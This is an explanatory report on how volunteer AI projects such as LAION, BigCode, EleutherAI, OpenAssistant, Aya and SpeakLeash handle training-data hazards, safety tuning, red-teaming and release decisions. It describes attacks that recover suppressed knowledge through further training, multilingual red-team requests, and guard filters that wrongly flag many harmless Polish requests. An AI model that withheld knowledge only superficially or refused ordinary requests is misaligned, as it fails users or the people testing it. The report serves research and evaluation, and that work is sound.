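Hash lists don't help find ordinary family photographs. Human Rights Watch found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION-5B, some with details that made the children easy to trace. It reported the pictures to LAION in a list of 399 links. LAION says only some of the links contained private information, but it removed them all, and Human Rights Watch confirmed the removal.

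Human Rights Watch found photographs of 720 children in the dataset after reviewing fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the total. These are probably a tiny fraction of the children in the dataset, but the rate can't be extrapolated to the whole because Human Rights Watch presumably searched where it expected to find children. Families wouldn't know to ask for a removal unless someone had told them that their photograph was there.

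Human Rights Watch could do this work only because LAION publishes its data. Thiel makes the same point about finding CSAM, and suspects that private companies' datasets also contain it, to varying degrees. Outsiders can't check those datasets, so the scandal centered on LAION.

### Old copies and trained models

LAION asked everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete or clean it. They can clean it by removing anything that isn't in Re-LAION-5B, the new version. LAION can't make anyone do this or find out who has.

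Some developers follow the advice. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) presents a dataset built from the cleaned version. *MONET* (2026) describes an open image dataset from May 2026 whose developers started with pictures from the original list and kept only those also in research-safe. This removed 1.29 million images. The original list was evidently still in use more than two years after LAION withdrew it.

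Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. The most serious case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, quote Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of information technology: "We can't take that back." Runway, which released the model, removed it from Hugging Face at about the time of LAION's relaunch, according to Global Village Space. A November 2024 case study by Thorn for Partnership on AI still described models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular means of generating CSAM in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse.

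It is unclear how much of this harm comes from the illegal images themselves. Thiel cautions in his report that they don't necessarily drastically affect what a model can produce, because a model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. Removing 2,236 links is worth doing for the victims, whose pictures would otherwise keep circulating as training data. To make a model less able to produce new abuse images, developers have to leave out most sexual images or most pictures of children. Research-safe leaves out most sexual images. LAION could have made it the only version, though that would have made work somewhat harder for researchers who study harmful content.

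### How BigCode removed personal information

Before training, BigCode masked the passwords and keys that programmers sometimes leave in the code they publish. A key is a long string that lets a program log in to an online service. A model that has learned a password or key may later print it for a stranger.

For SantaCoder, a small model released in December 2022, BigCode used regular expressions, which are search patterns for text of a particular form, to find private data. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that they were reasonably good at finding email and IP addresses. Names and passwords have no fixed form, so the team decided to train a detector for StarCoder.

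BigCode first needed examples of personal information in code. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,399 paid annotators in 35 countries marked it in 12,000 code samples, each about 50 lines long. On average, they worked 3.1 hours and earned $27. BigCode set the rate at $7.30 an hour and recruited only in countries where that bought at least as much as the highest US minimum wage buys in the United States.

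The annotators marked 22,950 items, but only 308 were keys. The team checked 300 files and found the labels for secret ID numbers so unreliable that it dropped that category. It then trained a small language model of about 125 million weights on the remaining labels. To make up for the shortage of keys and passwords, the team also trained it on 18,000 files that two earlier models had labelled automatically.

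The table gives the detector's results on 4,000 samples that BigCode had kept out of training. Precision is the share of flagged items that really were personal information. Recall is the share of real items that the detector found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Kind of information | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email addresses | 98% | 99% | 98% |
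| IP addresses | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 86% | 97% | 92% |
| Passwords | 71% | 96% | 82% |
| Keys | 62% | 81% | 70% |
| Usernames | 52% | 75% | 61% |

Hughes and colleagues summarize these results with an F1 score of 90%, which doesn't show the weakest ones. Recall matters most for privacy, and the detector missed almost one key in five. Keys are arguably the worst thing to miss, because anyone who gets a working one can use it immediately. The test samples contained only 118 keys, so the true miss rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

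The detector's precision is probably lower on real code than in the table. BigCode chose 7,100 of the samples because software had already found likely secrets in them. Keys are rarer in ordinary code, so a larger share of the detector's alarms there will be false. LAION's filters discarded so many harmless pictures for the same reason. The detector was still much better than the older method, which found only 49% of the keys and was wrong in 96% of the cases it flagged.

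BigCode replaced names, email addresses, keys and passwords with placeholders, and IP addresses with made-up ones. It set the detector to ignore some common false alarms, such as single-word names and very short passwords, which prevented needless changes to the code but left some real names in it. The team didn't use the detector for usernames because it was so poor at detecting them. In GitHub discussions, the team replaced participants' usernames with numbers but left the usernames of people who were only mentioned.

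Scanning all 815 gigabytes took 800 hours of chip time, about 0.25% of what BigCode used to train StarCoderBase. Labelling the samples was more expensive. Other projects can apply for access to the labelled samples, which BigCode approves case by case because the labels show where to find other people's secrets. BigCode published the masked training data as a separate dataset, StarCoderData. The Stack itself still contained personal information, and anyone who found their own there had to ask for its removal.

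*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports that BigCode reused the detector unchanged in 2024 and applied it to new sources, such as questions and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. Reuse takes little effort, but it also carried over the detector's weakness with keys.

### Screening open datasets in 2025 and 2026

Developers of more recent datasets tend to combine several detectors. After comparing its LAION images with research-safe, the MONET team ran two open classifiers and one of its own over the whole collection and removed another 1.19 million pictures that at least one of them flagged. This rule catches more sexual images than any single classifier would, but it also produces more false alarms. The team then took a few known sexual images, looked at the 100 most similar pictures left in the dataset and found nothing harmful, though this was a small check on 118.6 million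 images. MONET has hash-list checks only through LAION's work, so its pictures from other sources have had no comparable check for known abuse images.

CIDR, a dataset of industrial code from May 2026, has a stricter rule than BigCode's. Its software, described in *CIDR* (2026), looks for keys, passwords, personal names and client names, using word lists from the companies that supplied the code. It masks what it finds and scans again. If any secret or serious personal detail remains, the team withholds the whole repository until someone has investigated. To avoid breaking programs, the software searches only comments and quoted text, where most secrets are. A volunteer project could copy the rule for withholding repositories, but it would have no supplier to tell it which names to look for, and any key the software missed on both scans would remain in the released data.

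## How do they test and train a model against harmful behaviour?

Developers can act against harmful behaviour by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training corpus, tuning the model to handle harmful requests well, and testing it before release. EleutherAI has done the most thorough work on the corpus, and OpenAssistant and Aya on tuning. BigScience tested BLOOM in many ways, but few of its tests concerned harm.

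### Filtering biology out of the training text

A model that has learned to withhold an answer usually still contains the knowledge behind it, and further training can make the model reveal it. This is a particular problem for open-weight models. EleutherAI therefore worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute and researchers at Oxford to find out whether they could keep a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place.

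*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used WMDP-Bio instead of real weapons information. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. If filtering the training data keeps a model from learning this material, it should also work on more dangerous material of the same kind.

Their filter has two stages:

1. Software searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. About 92% passed at this stage.
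2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it considers too close to the unwanted knowledge. The team trained it on 198,184 documents, including biology texts that experts had labelled.

The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 chips. The classifier took an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the model, because it had to process only a small part of the corpus.

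The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, it used only the blocklist on the first 500 billion tokens, which removed 8.42% of the documents. It used the classifier only on the last 50 billion tokens, and only in a "weak" version of the filter, where the classifier cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The team preferred to lose some harmless science rather than miss dangerous documents.

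The effect was hard to measure because many WMDP-Bio questions can be answered correctly without knowing the biology. The team had trained its unfiltered model until it answered half of them correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing, but always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%. So the team discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also made a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

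On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a leading method for suppressing knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They caution that removing so much text may still have effects that standard tests don't detect.

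### How long does the ignorance last?

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the unwanted biology. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models also still lacked this knowledge after further training on unrelated text, while the same kind of training quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Many people adapt open models for innocent reasons, so a safeguard that such training removes is of little use.

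O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not very many. They expect good training material to be a bigger obstacle than computing, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But they say it is poorly understood how the effort of collecting such material relates to the damage it could do.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool, although a person with such a tool could read the results without the model. Circuit breaking helped limit this use, but no combination of defences withstood every test. The experiments covered only fairly small models that had not been tuned as assistants.

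Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Two other research groups had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact, whereas a model needs no rare knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. If so, filtering could keep a model from knowing how to alter a virus but not from insulting people.

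A grassroots project that is already training a model from scratch can afford the filter, but filtering doesn't help projects like SpeakLeash that build on a company's weights. Filtering also limits how open a project can be. The team released its models and code but withheld the documents it had filtered out, because publishing them would have given people a ready-made collection of the material it wanted models not to learn.

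### OpenAssistant's rules for dangerous requests

Tuning determines how a model uses the information it has. Kilcher and colleagues gave OpenAssistant's volunteers rules for answering risky questions, based on informed consent. Under these rules, the assistant should warn people about the dangers and about its own tendency to make mistakes, rather than refuse to discuss whole subjects. It should also tell anyone who asks about medicine, law or chemistry that they need a professional's opinion before acting.

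Contributors were not allowed to encourage violence, reveal strangers' private information, or give details that could be used for self-harm to anyone they had reason to suspect intended it. Everything they wrote had to be legal in Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and their own country.

OpenAssistant's rules also instructed people not to write requests that the assistant could only refuse. This kept unpleasant material off the website, but it probably left the dataset short of refusals. People write the same kind of request in red-teaming, where they deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

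Volunteers also did most of the checking. If several people marked a message as spam, the software removed it. Moderators reviewed messages that volunteers had labelled as hate speech, sexual content or personal information. Since there were few moderators, the website gave them a "Trollboard", which ranked contributors by the complaints and negative labels they received.

To check the moderation, the team ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 3,422 deleted and 71,359 retained messages. The deleted messages scored higher in every category, averaging 1.39% for sexually explicit text, compared with 0.18% for the retained ones. The moderators were evidently removing the right sort of message, but the averages don't show how many harmful ones they missed. Scores were low even among the deleted messages, because moderators also removed text for factual errors or bad grammar.

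OpenAssistant then combined many people's rankings into one using Tideman's method, which compares the answers in pairs. Suppose two volunteers rank three answers A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, and two of the three prefer A to B. The method accepts the strongest majorities first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted, which gives A, B, C. The reward model learns from this single order, which doesn't record that one of the three volunteers ranked B first.

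The team observed that its tuned models largely followed the guidelines. But the four benchmarks in its main results measure ability, not how often the models gave harmful answers. Kilcher and colleagues recommended using the models only for academic research and warned that they might behave unsafely.

### Aya's machine-written refusals

Aya's developers tested how the original Aya model, which had no specific safety tuning, responded to malicious requests. Human raters working in English, Arabic and Hindi judged 89–90% of its answers harmful. An answer counted as harmful if it stayed on topic and gave the person something they could act on.

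The volunteers who had written Aya's requests and answers did not write its refusals. *Aya Model* describes how the team produced them by machine:

1. The team took harmful requests from two published collections and used software to translate them into Aya's other languages.
2. It gave each request to an early version of Aya, together with an instruction to check for harmful intent and decline if it found any.
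3. It removed the instruction and paired the original request with the refusal.
4. It added these pairs to the tuning data, where they had a weight of 3%, so that the model would learn to refuse without the instruction.

After this tuning, human raters found harmful answers to only 4–11% of the test requests. Scores on general tests fell by 0.2 to 3.2 points. On ordinary requests, raters preferred the original model's answers 36% of the time and the safer model's 28%, and called the rest a tie. The team checked the English and Turkish answers for needless refusals and found one arguable case. The raters' main complaint was that refusals were repetitive and overly apologetic.

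Some of Aya's tendency to refuse requests came from its sponsor, Cohere. In early trials, its refusals often included a statement that Cohere had trained it. The team concluded that it had learned to refuse from tuning data generated by Command, Cohere's commercial model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that machine-generated tuning data moves important decisions from contributors to the model that judges the answers and the people who instruct it. Using such data was practical for Aya, since few volunteers want to write thousands of refusals, and it would have been hard to find people to do it in 101 languages. But the nearly 3,000 volunteers who worked on Aya did not necessarily decide what it should refuse.

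The test also covered a narrow range of harms. It used machine translations of the same English requests, so it couldn't reveal dangers specific to one country. The developers also left out sophisticated attempts to get around the model's refusals.

### Red-teaming in eight languages

Cohere's researchers addressed the first of these gaps in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) by paying native speakers to write 7,419 harmful requests in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. The writers labelled each request as a global harm, which people anywhere would recognise, or a local one, which people would recognise only if they knew a culture or its history. For instance, a Filipino writer asked why the Badjao shouldn't receive an education. The Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine school system has left out,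 so a tester in California might not notice the insult.

About a third of the requests were local. The share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, though some of this variation may come from writers understanding the labels differently.

The team needed more examples for tuning, so it took 100 requests per language and had Cohere's Command R+ model write variations. Two models answered each request, and OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the better answer. The team then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It minimises the following quantity:

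loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here x is the request, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before this stage of training. β sets how strongly the preferences count, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before this stage.

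About 15% of the examples concerned safety and the rest were ordinary requests. The team tested the trained model in six languages. After a round of ordinary tuning and then DPO, the model gave 54.7% fewer harmful answers, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's on 71% of general requests. On the requests that native speakers had written, harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic but only 32.1% in French, where answers to local requests got worse. The team could not explain this.

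More surprisingly, training on local harms alone reduced harmful answers to global requests by 77.8%, compared with 66.2% for training on global harms alone. Requests that need cultural knowledge may therefore be useful even to a developer that cares mostly about universal dangers. The result is worth replicating, because GPT-4 judged the answers and the team suspects that GPT-4 is less reliable on local harms.

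There are good reasons for that suspicion. On a sample that paid native speakers also rated, the people found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did:

| Model | Harmful answers according to GPT-4 | Harmful answers according to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety tuning | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| After ordinary tuning and DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% |

Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between GPT-4 and human raters as high, at 67% for the original model and 80% for the tuned one. Both found that tuning reduced harmful responses, by 53% according to GPT-4 and 46% according to people. But a developer who relied on GPT-4 would think that one harmful request in seven still worked after tuning, while native speakers would put it at almost one in three.

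### SpeakLeash's survey of harmful Polish

SpeakLeash asked volunteers to judge harmful text because it needed labelled examples for Bielik Guard, a small classifier that checks the messages people send to a chatbot. It kept the volunteers' disagreements. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,500 volunteers gave more than 60,000 ratings to 6,885 Polish texts, which came from anonymised chatbot requests and social media. Of these ratings, 25,000 arrived in the first week. A public counter of completed ratings helped keep people interested.

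Volunteers marked each text as hateful, vulgar, sexual, criminal, encouraging self-harm, or none of these. SpeakLeash trained its classifier on the percentage of volunteers who chose each category, whereas OpenAssistant had merged its volunteers' rankings into one. If 66% of volunteers call a text hateful, the classifier learns to give it a score of about 0.66, and whoever uses the classifier chooses the cutoff. This seems a better way to treat slang and dark humour, which reasonable people judge differently.

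The larger of two versions had an F1 score of 92% for recognising sexual content, but only 67% for hate. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the lower score to the subjectivity of hate speech. They don't publish the usual measures of agreement between raters, because those assume that each text has one correct label. This is consistent with their approach, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell real differences of opinion from careless labelling.

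The first release flagged too many harmless texts as criminal, so the developers adjusted it. The smaller classifier then caught 56% of a separate set of 520 toxic requests, almost all about crime, down from 70% before the change. The developers accepted this because users who meet too many false alarms may switch the filter off. Crime was the rarest category in the survey, with 311 texts, so more volunteer ratings there might reduce both false alarms and missed requests.

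### What did BigScience test on BLOOM?

In late June 2022, as BLOOM's training was ending, Jernite and colleagues wrote that decisions about its release should rest on "an extensive understanding of its capabilities and behavior". Participants had proposed tests and put them in a common format at a hackathon, and the project planned to run them during and after the final phase of training. The test suite was still in development about two weeks before 11 July, the estimated release date in the model's documentation (BigScience, 2022).

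Most of the tests Le Scao and colleagues reported that November measured abilities such as translating, summarising and writing code. Their own test for harm was a "preliminary study" of bias in two of BLOOM's 46 human languages, English and French. It used 1,677 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". The researchers asked BLOOM which statement was more likely or realistic. A model with no systematic preference for stereotypes should choose the stereotyped sentence about half the time.

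BLOOM scored 49.78% in English and 50.61% in French. The largest departure from 50% in English was for religion, at 53.82%. Le Scao and colleagues concluded that bias appeared limited, but the test is weak evidence for this because a model that didn't understand the question would also score about 50%. That is a real possibility for BLOOM, whose average results on several English comprehension tasks were close to chance without worked examples.

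The sentences BigScience used also had problems. They came from a revised version of a dataset called CrowS-Pairs. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) reports that an audit of the original found only 3% of its samples admissible. The revision fixed some of the faults and added 200 pairs based on stereotypes from French speakers, but most of the material was originally American. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which introduced the original dataset, states that its biases are specific to the United States and warns against using a low score to claim that a model is free of bias. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that some of the non-stereotyped sentences sound implausible, which could lead a model to reject them for the wrong reason.

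Jernite and colleagues had already written that such tests can expose severe bias but can't rule it out, and that multilingual models need tests made for each culture. BigScience had participants from dozens of countries who were well suited to making these tests, but they had little time.

Le Scao and colleagues also reproduced results from HELM, an outside evaluation in English. BLOOM ranked among the best models for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average. The paper reports no red-teaming and no test of whether BLOOM would help someone do something dangerous. This omission was less obvious in 2022 than it would be now, since BLOOM was only a base model. But other people soon tuned it to follow instructions, so many users would never use the version that was tested.

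### Does safety carry over to other languages?

Developers often tune and test models for safety in English and hope the results carry over to other languages. Aakanksha and colleagues cite several studies in which the results did not carry over. One tested ten languages and found more unsafe answers outside English. Another found more unsafe and irrelevant answers in languages with little training data.

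Aya seems to contradict this. Before Aya was safety-tuned, GPT-4 judged 65% of its answers to malicious requests harmful in Zulu and 71% in Scottish Gaelic, compared with about 82% in English. But this version had no safety tuning in any language, so there was none to weaken outside English. *Aya Model* suggests that the model caused less harm in Zulu and Scottish Gaelic because it was less able to give correct, usable answers. If so, a low rate of harm in Zulu can reflect poor ability in the language, and the rate may rise as models improve. A developer should therefore test how well the model answers ordinary requests in the same language before calling it safe.

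After safety tuning, about 5% of Aya's answers were harmful by GPT-4's judgment, on average across the languages tested. Zulu was the only sub-Saharan African language included, and no Zulu speaker checked GPT-4's ratings. In the languages where people did check, GPT-4 tended to underestimate harm slightly.

Safety filters can also fail in the opposite direction, by blocking harmless requests. Wróbel and colleagues ran several on 3,000 random requests from Polish chatbot users. Annotators then judged every flagged request by the definition of harm that belonged to the filter in question. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of requests:

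| Filter | Flagged | Harmful | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bielik Guard, smaller version (SpeakLeash) | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard (other Polish researchers) | 206 | 65 | 141 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion weights (Meta) | 323 | 44 | 279 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion weights (Meta) | 537 | 42 | 495 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion weights (Alibaba) | 581 | 66 | 515 |

Meta's smaller filter and Alibaba's wrongly flagged about one Polish request in six. They didn't catch more harmful requests, either. Bielik Guard correctly flagged 66, as many as any other filter, though the filters define harm differently and may not have caught the same ones. Nobody checked the requests that every filter had passed, so the number of harmful ones they missed is unknown. SpeakLeash also ran the comparison itself, and had trained its classifier partly on Polish chatbot requests. Still, a Polish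 company that installed Meta's or Alibaba's filter without testing it would annoy many of its customers.

Polish is much better served than most African languages, with tens of millions of speakers online and its own supercomputing centre. If company filters make this many mistakes in Polish, developers shouldn't assume that the filters work in Hausa or Dholuo. Developers may find this hard to check, because SpeakLeash's method needs real chatbot requests and many volunteers with internet access.

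### Do volunteers find harms that companies miss?

BigScience wanted people who had not built BLOOM to examine it, because they might bring different perspectives. This reasoning is plausible, since a company's testers may share a language, an employer and a set of assumptions, while an open project can attract people who notice different things.

But openness doesn't guarantee a varied group. OpenAssistant surveyed its contributors through its Discord server, and 89.1% of the 270 respondents were male, with a median age of 26. Kilcher and colleagues apply these figures to the annotators in general, but the respondents were only about 2% of them and came from the most active part of the community, so the true proportions could be quite different. English and Spanish dominated the dataset, and Spanish was so common partly because prominent figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised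 the project. A small number of very active people also wrote a significant share of the messages, so their values influenced the dataset more than those of most of the 13,500 contributors.

SpeakLeash publishes no information on its raters' age, sex or background. It recruited them through webinars, social media and the community around Bielik, which probably favoured people already interested in AI. This matters most for hate speech. If few Roma or Ukrainians took part, for example, the percentages could understate how hateful a text about those groups is.

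The best evidence that local knowledge uncovers new harms comes from Aya's red-teaming, which used paid testers. This supports using native speakers, whether they are volunteers or hired by a company, as Cohere's were. The advantage of volunteers is that a non-profit can afford many of them. SpeakLeash collected an average of eight or nine opinions per text, which few small organisations could pay for.

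Volunteers are likely to avoid tedious or distressing red-teaming, as well as other unappealing safety work. At OpenAssistant, writing opening requests was so popular that the project held a lottery to choose which requests to continue. In the published dataset, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consist of a single request with no reply.

None of these studies directly compares volunteers with a company's testers. A fair comparison would give both groups the same model and the same number of hours. Native speakers would then count the distinct harms each group found, without knowing which group was which.

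## How do they decide whether to release a model?

A test can keep a dangerous model off the internet only if some result would make its developers withhold it. EleutherAI, BigScience and BigCode all gave reasons for releasing their best-known models, but none seems to have published in advance which test results would stop a release. They relied on a general argument that release would do more good than harm, which EleutherAI set out in the most detail.

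### Two copies of GPT-2

The dispute over releasing language models goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest version. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released them in stages and published the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, after nine months.

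Other people copied the full model during the delay. Connor Leahy, a student who later co-founded EleutherAI, trained a version and kept it private. In *Addendum*, a note on that decision, Leahy accepted that releasing his version would matter much less than releasing OpenAI's original, but he thought someone could save a lot of computing by starting from it to build a stronger model. A team at Brown University did release its copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

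Leahy's caution had little practical effect once the Brown model was available. A volunteer who withholds a model only delays access until someone less cautious publishes a similar one, and copying also gets cheaper. By 2024, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

### EleutherAI's case for release

While its replication of GPT-3 was still under way, EleutherAI defended the plan to publish it in a blog post that makes five main claims:

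1. Some important safety research needs a large model's weights. This is especially true of interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models.
2. Models of GPT-3's size are not catastrophically dangerous, because GPT-3 already exists and no catastrophe has followed. Researchers can therefore study such models before more dangerous ones arrive.
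3. OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published its paper on GPT-3, which showed how simple such a model is to build.
4. The most dangerous 1% of actors will probably cause more than 99% of the harm, and it is futile to try to keep the technology from them.
5. Secrecy is weak security. Language models are only the latest tool for manipulating people, and researchers need to study the attacks to develop defences.

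EleutherAI concluded that releasing a GPT-3-like model would be good for society on balance. It made an exception for a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion weights (nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what such a system might do.

### What the claims assume

The claim that releases help research has the best evidence. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists papers that earlier open releases made possible, on the limits and ethics of language models. But a release helps research only if nobody has already published a model that would do as well. According to EleutherAI's history of the project, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model in February 2022 but was tied for sixth by the end of that year.

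Researchers may also need models suited to their research more than they need large ones. EleutherAI offered the partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, and at first received no serious requests. In December 2022 it released Pythia, a set of smaller models designed for studying how models change during training. Two papers cited Pythia within a week.

GPT-3's record is weaker evidence that open release is safe. People used GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, where the company could monitor them and cut them off. A year or so without a catastrophe under those conditions is little evidence of what would happen with the same model on thousands of private computers. EleutherAI argued only that such models were not "world-endingly dangerous", so its argument does not cover fraud or harassment.

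A related problem is that the exception for a quadrillion weights measures danger by size. Models have since become far more capable, but no developer has announced one near a quadrillion weights, so a project that followed the example literally would have had no reason to withhold any of them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more useful limit, which is that developers should not open-source a model, at least initially, if its risks are extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. Someone still has to estimate the risks, but the limit doesn't depend on the number of weights.

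EleutherAI supported the 99% figure, which nobody has measured, by citing six large models from other well-funded developers. At least two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, first appeared before the GPT-3 paper, so they aren't evidence of the paper's effect. They do support the broader point that companies with enough money could build such models anyway.

EleutherAI's own experience suggests it was wrong to add that if volunteers could do it in their free time on donated computers, "just about anyone can". The group took 19 months to release a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3. A global chip shortage held up the work until CoreWeave built the group a cluster. The GPT-3 paper may have given companies all the information they needed, but most individuals still couldn't run a comparable model until someone published the weights.

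The claim about dangerous actors makes sense for state propaganda, since governments can pay for their own models. Black and colleagues similarly argue that the companies and governments able to train large models are far more likely to cause large-scale harm than "a random individual". That is probably true of any one person, but a released model is available to everyone, including the few individuals who most want to cause harm. The claim would fail if a model gave a small group an ability that previously required a state's money or expertise.

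The objection to secrecy comes from computer security, where publishing a flaw lets people repair it. Society's weakness to propaganda can't be repaired in the same way. EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text" and noted that nobody had banned Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* had already questioned that comparison in the debate over GPT-2. One difference is that a person with Photoshop has to edit each picture, while a language model can write thousands of different messages overnight. Still, EleutherAI was right that delaying a release does little good unless someone uses the time to prepare.

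### Did open models speed up AI development?

Some people who worried about advanced AI objected that open replication would help developers build it sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. Hobbhahn and Räuker discuss this objection in an essay on AI acceleration, where a rough search found 533 papers on AI safety from 2021, compared with about 35,000 on AI in general. If papers that use an open model divide in the same proportion, there will be about 65 on other topics for each one on safety.

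An EleutherAI member replied in the comments that the group's models were far behind the best ones and would add very little to progress towards human-level AI. The member also argued that research on controlling such systems might well be impossible without large models. Another commenter agreed that open models helped safety research but pointed out that researchers with no interest in safety could benefit from the same access.

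Black and colleagues gave two reasons to expect that the release would do little to speed up AI progress. The organisations pushing hardest for more capable AI already had stronger models, and everyone already knew the most valuable lesson, that making models larger works. The release would mainly benefit people with less money and equipment. But Black and colleagues warned that this argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release".

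This answer is convincing for the largest laboratories but less so for smaller companies, which have less money and equipment. CoreWeave and a partner were offering GPT-NeoX-20B through a new online service a week before anyone could download it. EleutherAI's other releases, such as its training software and the Pile, may also have sped up the field more than its models did. A model that falls to sixth place within a year probably has less lasting influence than tools that other developers build into their work.

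### How EleutherAI chose a release date

EleutherAI's history of GPT-NeoX-20B describes an informal process. The team finished its readiness checks and started the training run when nobody objected. It had planned to release the model at the end of 2021, but the model was still improving, so training continued until late January. The team then announced the model and promised to publish the weights on 9 February.

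EleutherAI's *Announcing 20B* (2022) explains that the seven-day wait was a thank-you to donors of computing power, so it wasn't a safety measure. The team spent that week in "a mad dash of writing, benchmarking, and analysis" to finish a draft paper. CoreWeave's customers were already using the model, and the team would have had to break a public promise if it wanted to act on an alarming test result.

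The announcement also reported that GPT-NeoX-20B did worse than an existing model with 13 billion weights on some standard tests. The team later found that a bug introduced when it merged the model's files had lowered the scores. Such errors matter for safety because EleutherAI argued for release partly on the grounds that its models were well behind the leaders, and a bug like this can make a team believe a model is weaker than it is. In this case, the difference was too small to matter much.

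### BLOOM and StarCoder

BigScience wanted to publish BLOOM because it had built the model for research. Jernite and colleagues explain that the project hoped people could study it wherever they lived or worked. BigScience planned to make the weights broadly available "once training is over". Jernite and colleagues discuss how to release BLOOM responsibly, with detailed documentation and a licence that forbids certain uses. They don't name any test result that would have led BigScience to withhold the model.

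BigScience wanted outsiders to look for problems it had missed, but they could start only once it was too late to withdraw the model. The project could have given selected researchers early access and heard from them before deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI had worked with outside partners in this way during the staged release of GPT-2. But giving some researchers access first would have conflicted with BigScience's wish to treat researchers equally, and the project had little time left for another round of testing.

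BigCode released a small model, SantaCoder, in December 2022 and the much larger StarCoder in May 2023. This resembles OpenAI's staged release, but OpenAI used the time between versions to look for misuse and reassess the risks, while BigCode used it to improve the next model, for instance by training a better detector for private data. It is unclear whether anyone studied how people were using SantaCoder before BigCode went ahead with the larger model.

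StarCoder presented a new risk, though probably a modest one. People who wanted to write malicious code could now use a model as good as OpenAI's code-cushman-001 without a company monitoring them. BigCode's main precautions were masking private data, providing a tool to trace copied code and restricting uses in the licence, none of which could have led it to cancel the release.

| Model | Developer's decision | Main reason | Published result that would have stopped release |
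| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of GPT-2 | Leahy withheld it in 2019 | It might give others a shortcut to a stronger model | Not applicable |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI released it in February 2022 | Safety and ethics researchers needed access | None found |
| BLOOM | BigScience released it in July 2022 | Outsiders should be able to study it | None found |
| StarCoder | BigCode released it in May 2023, after a smaller model | Code models should have an open alternative | None found |

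There is no clear case of a grassroots project withholding a finished model because of its risks. Leahy was acting alone when he withheld his, before EleutherAI existed. Volunteer groups have been more willing to withhold findings and data. Leahy has said that EleutherAI kept at least two discoveries private for a time, including chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by getting it to write out its reasoning first. EleutherAI and its partners also withheld the biology texts from their filtering experiment.

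### What Leahy and Biderman have said since

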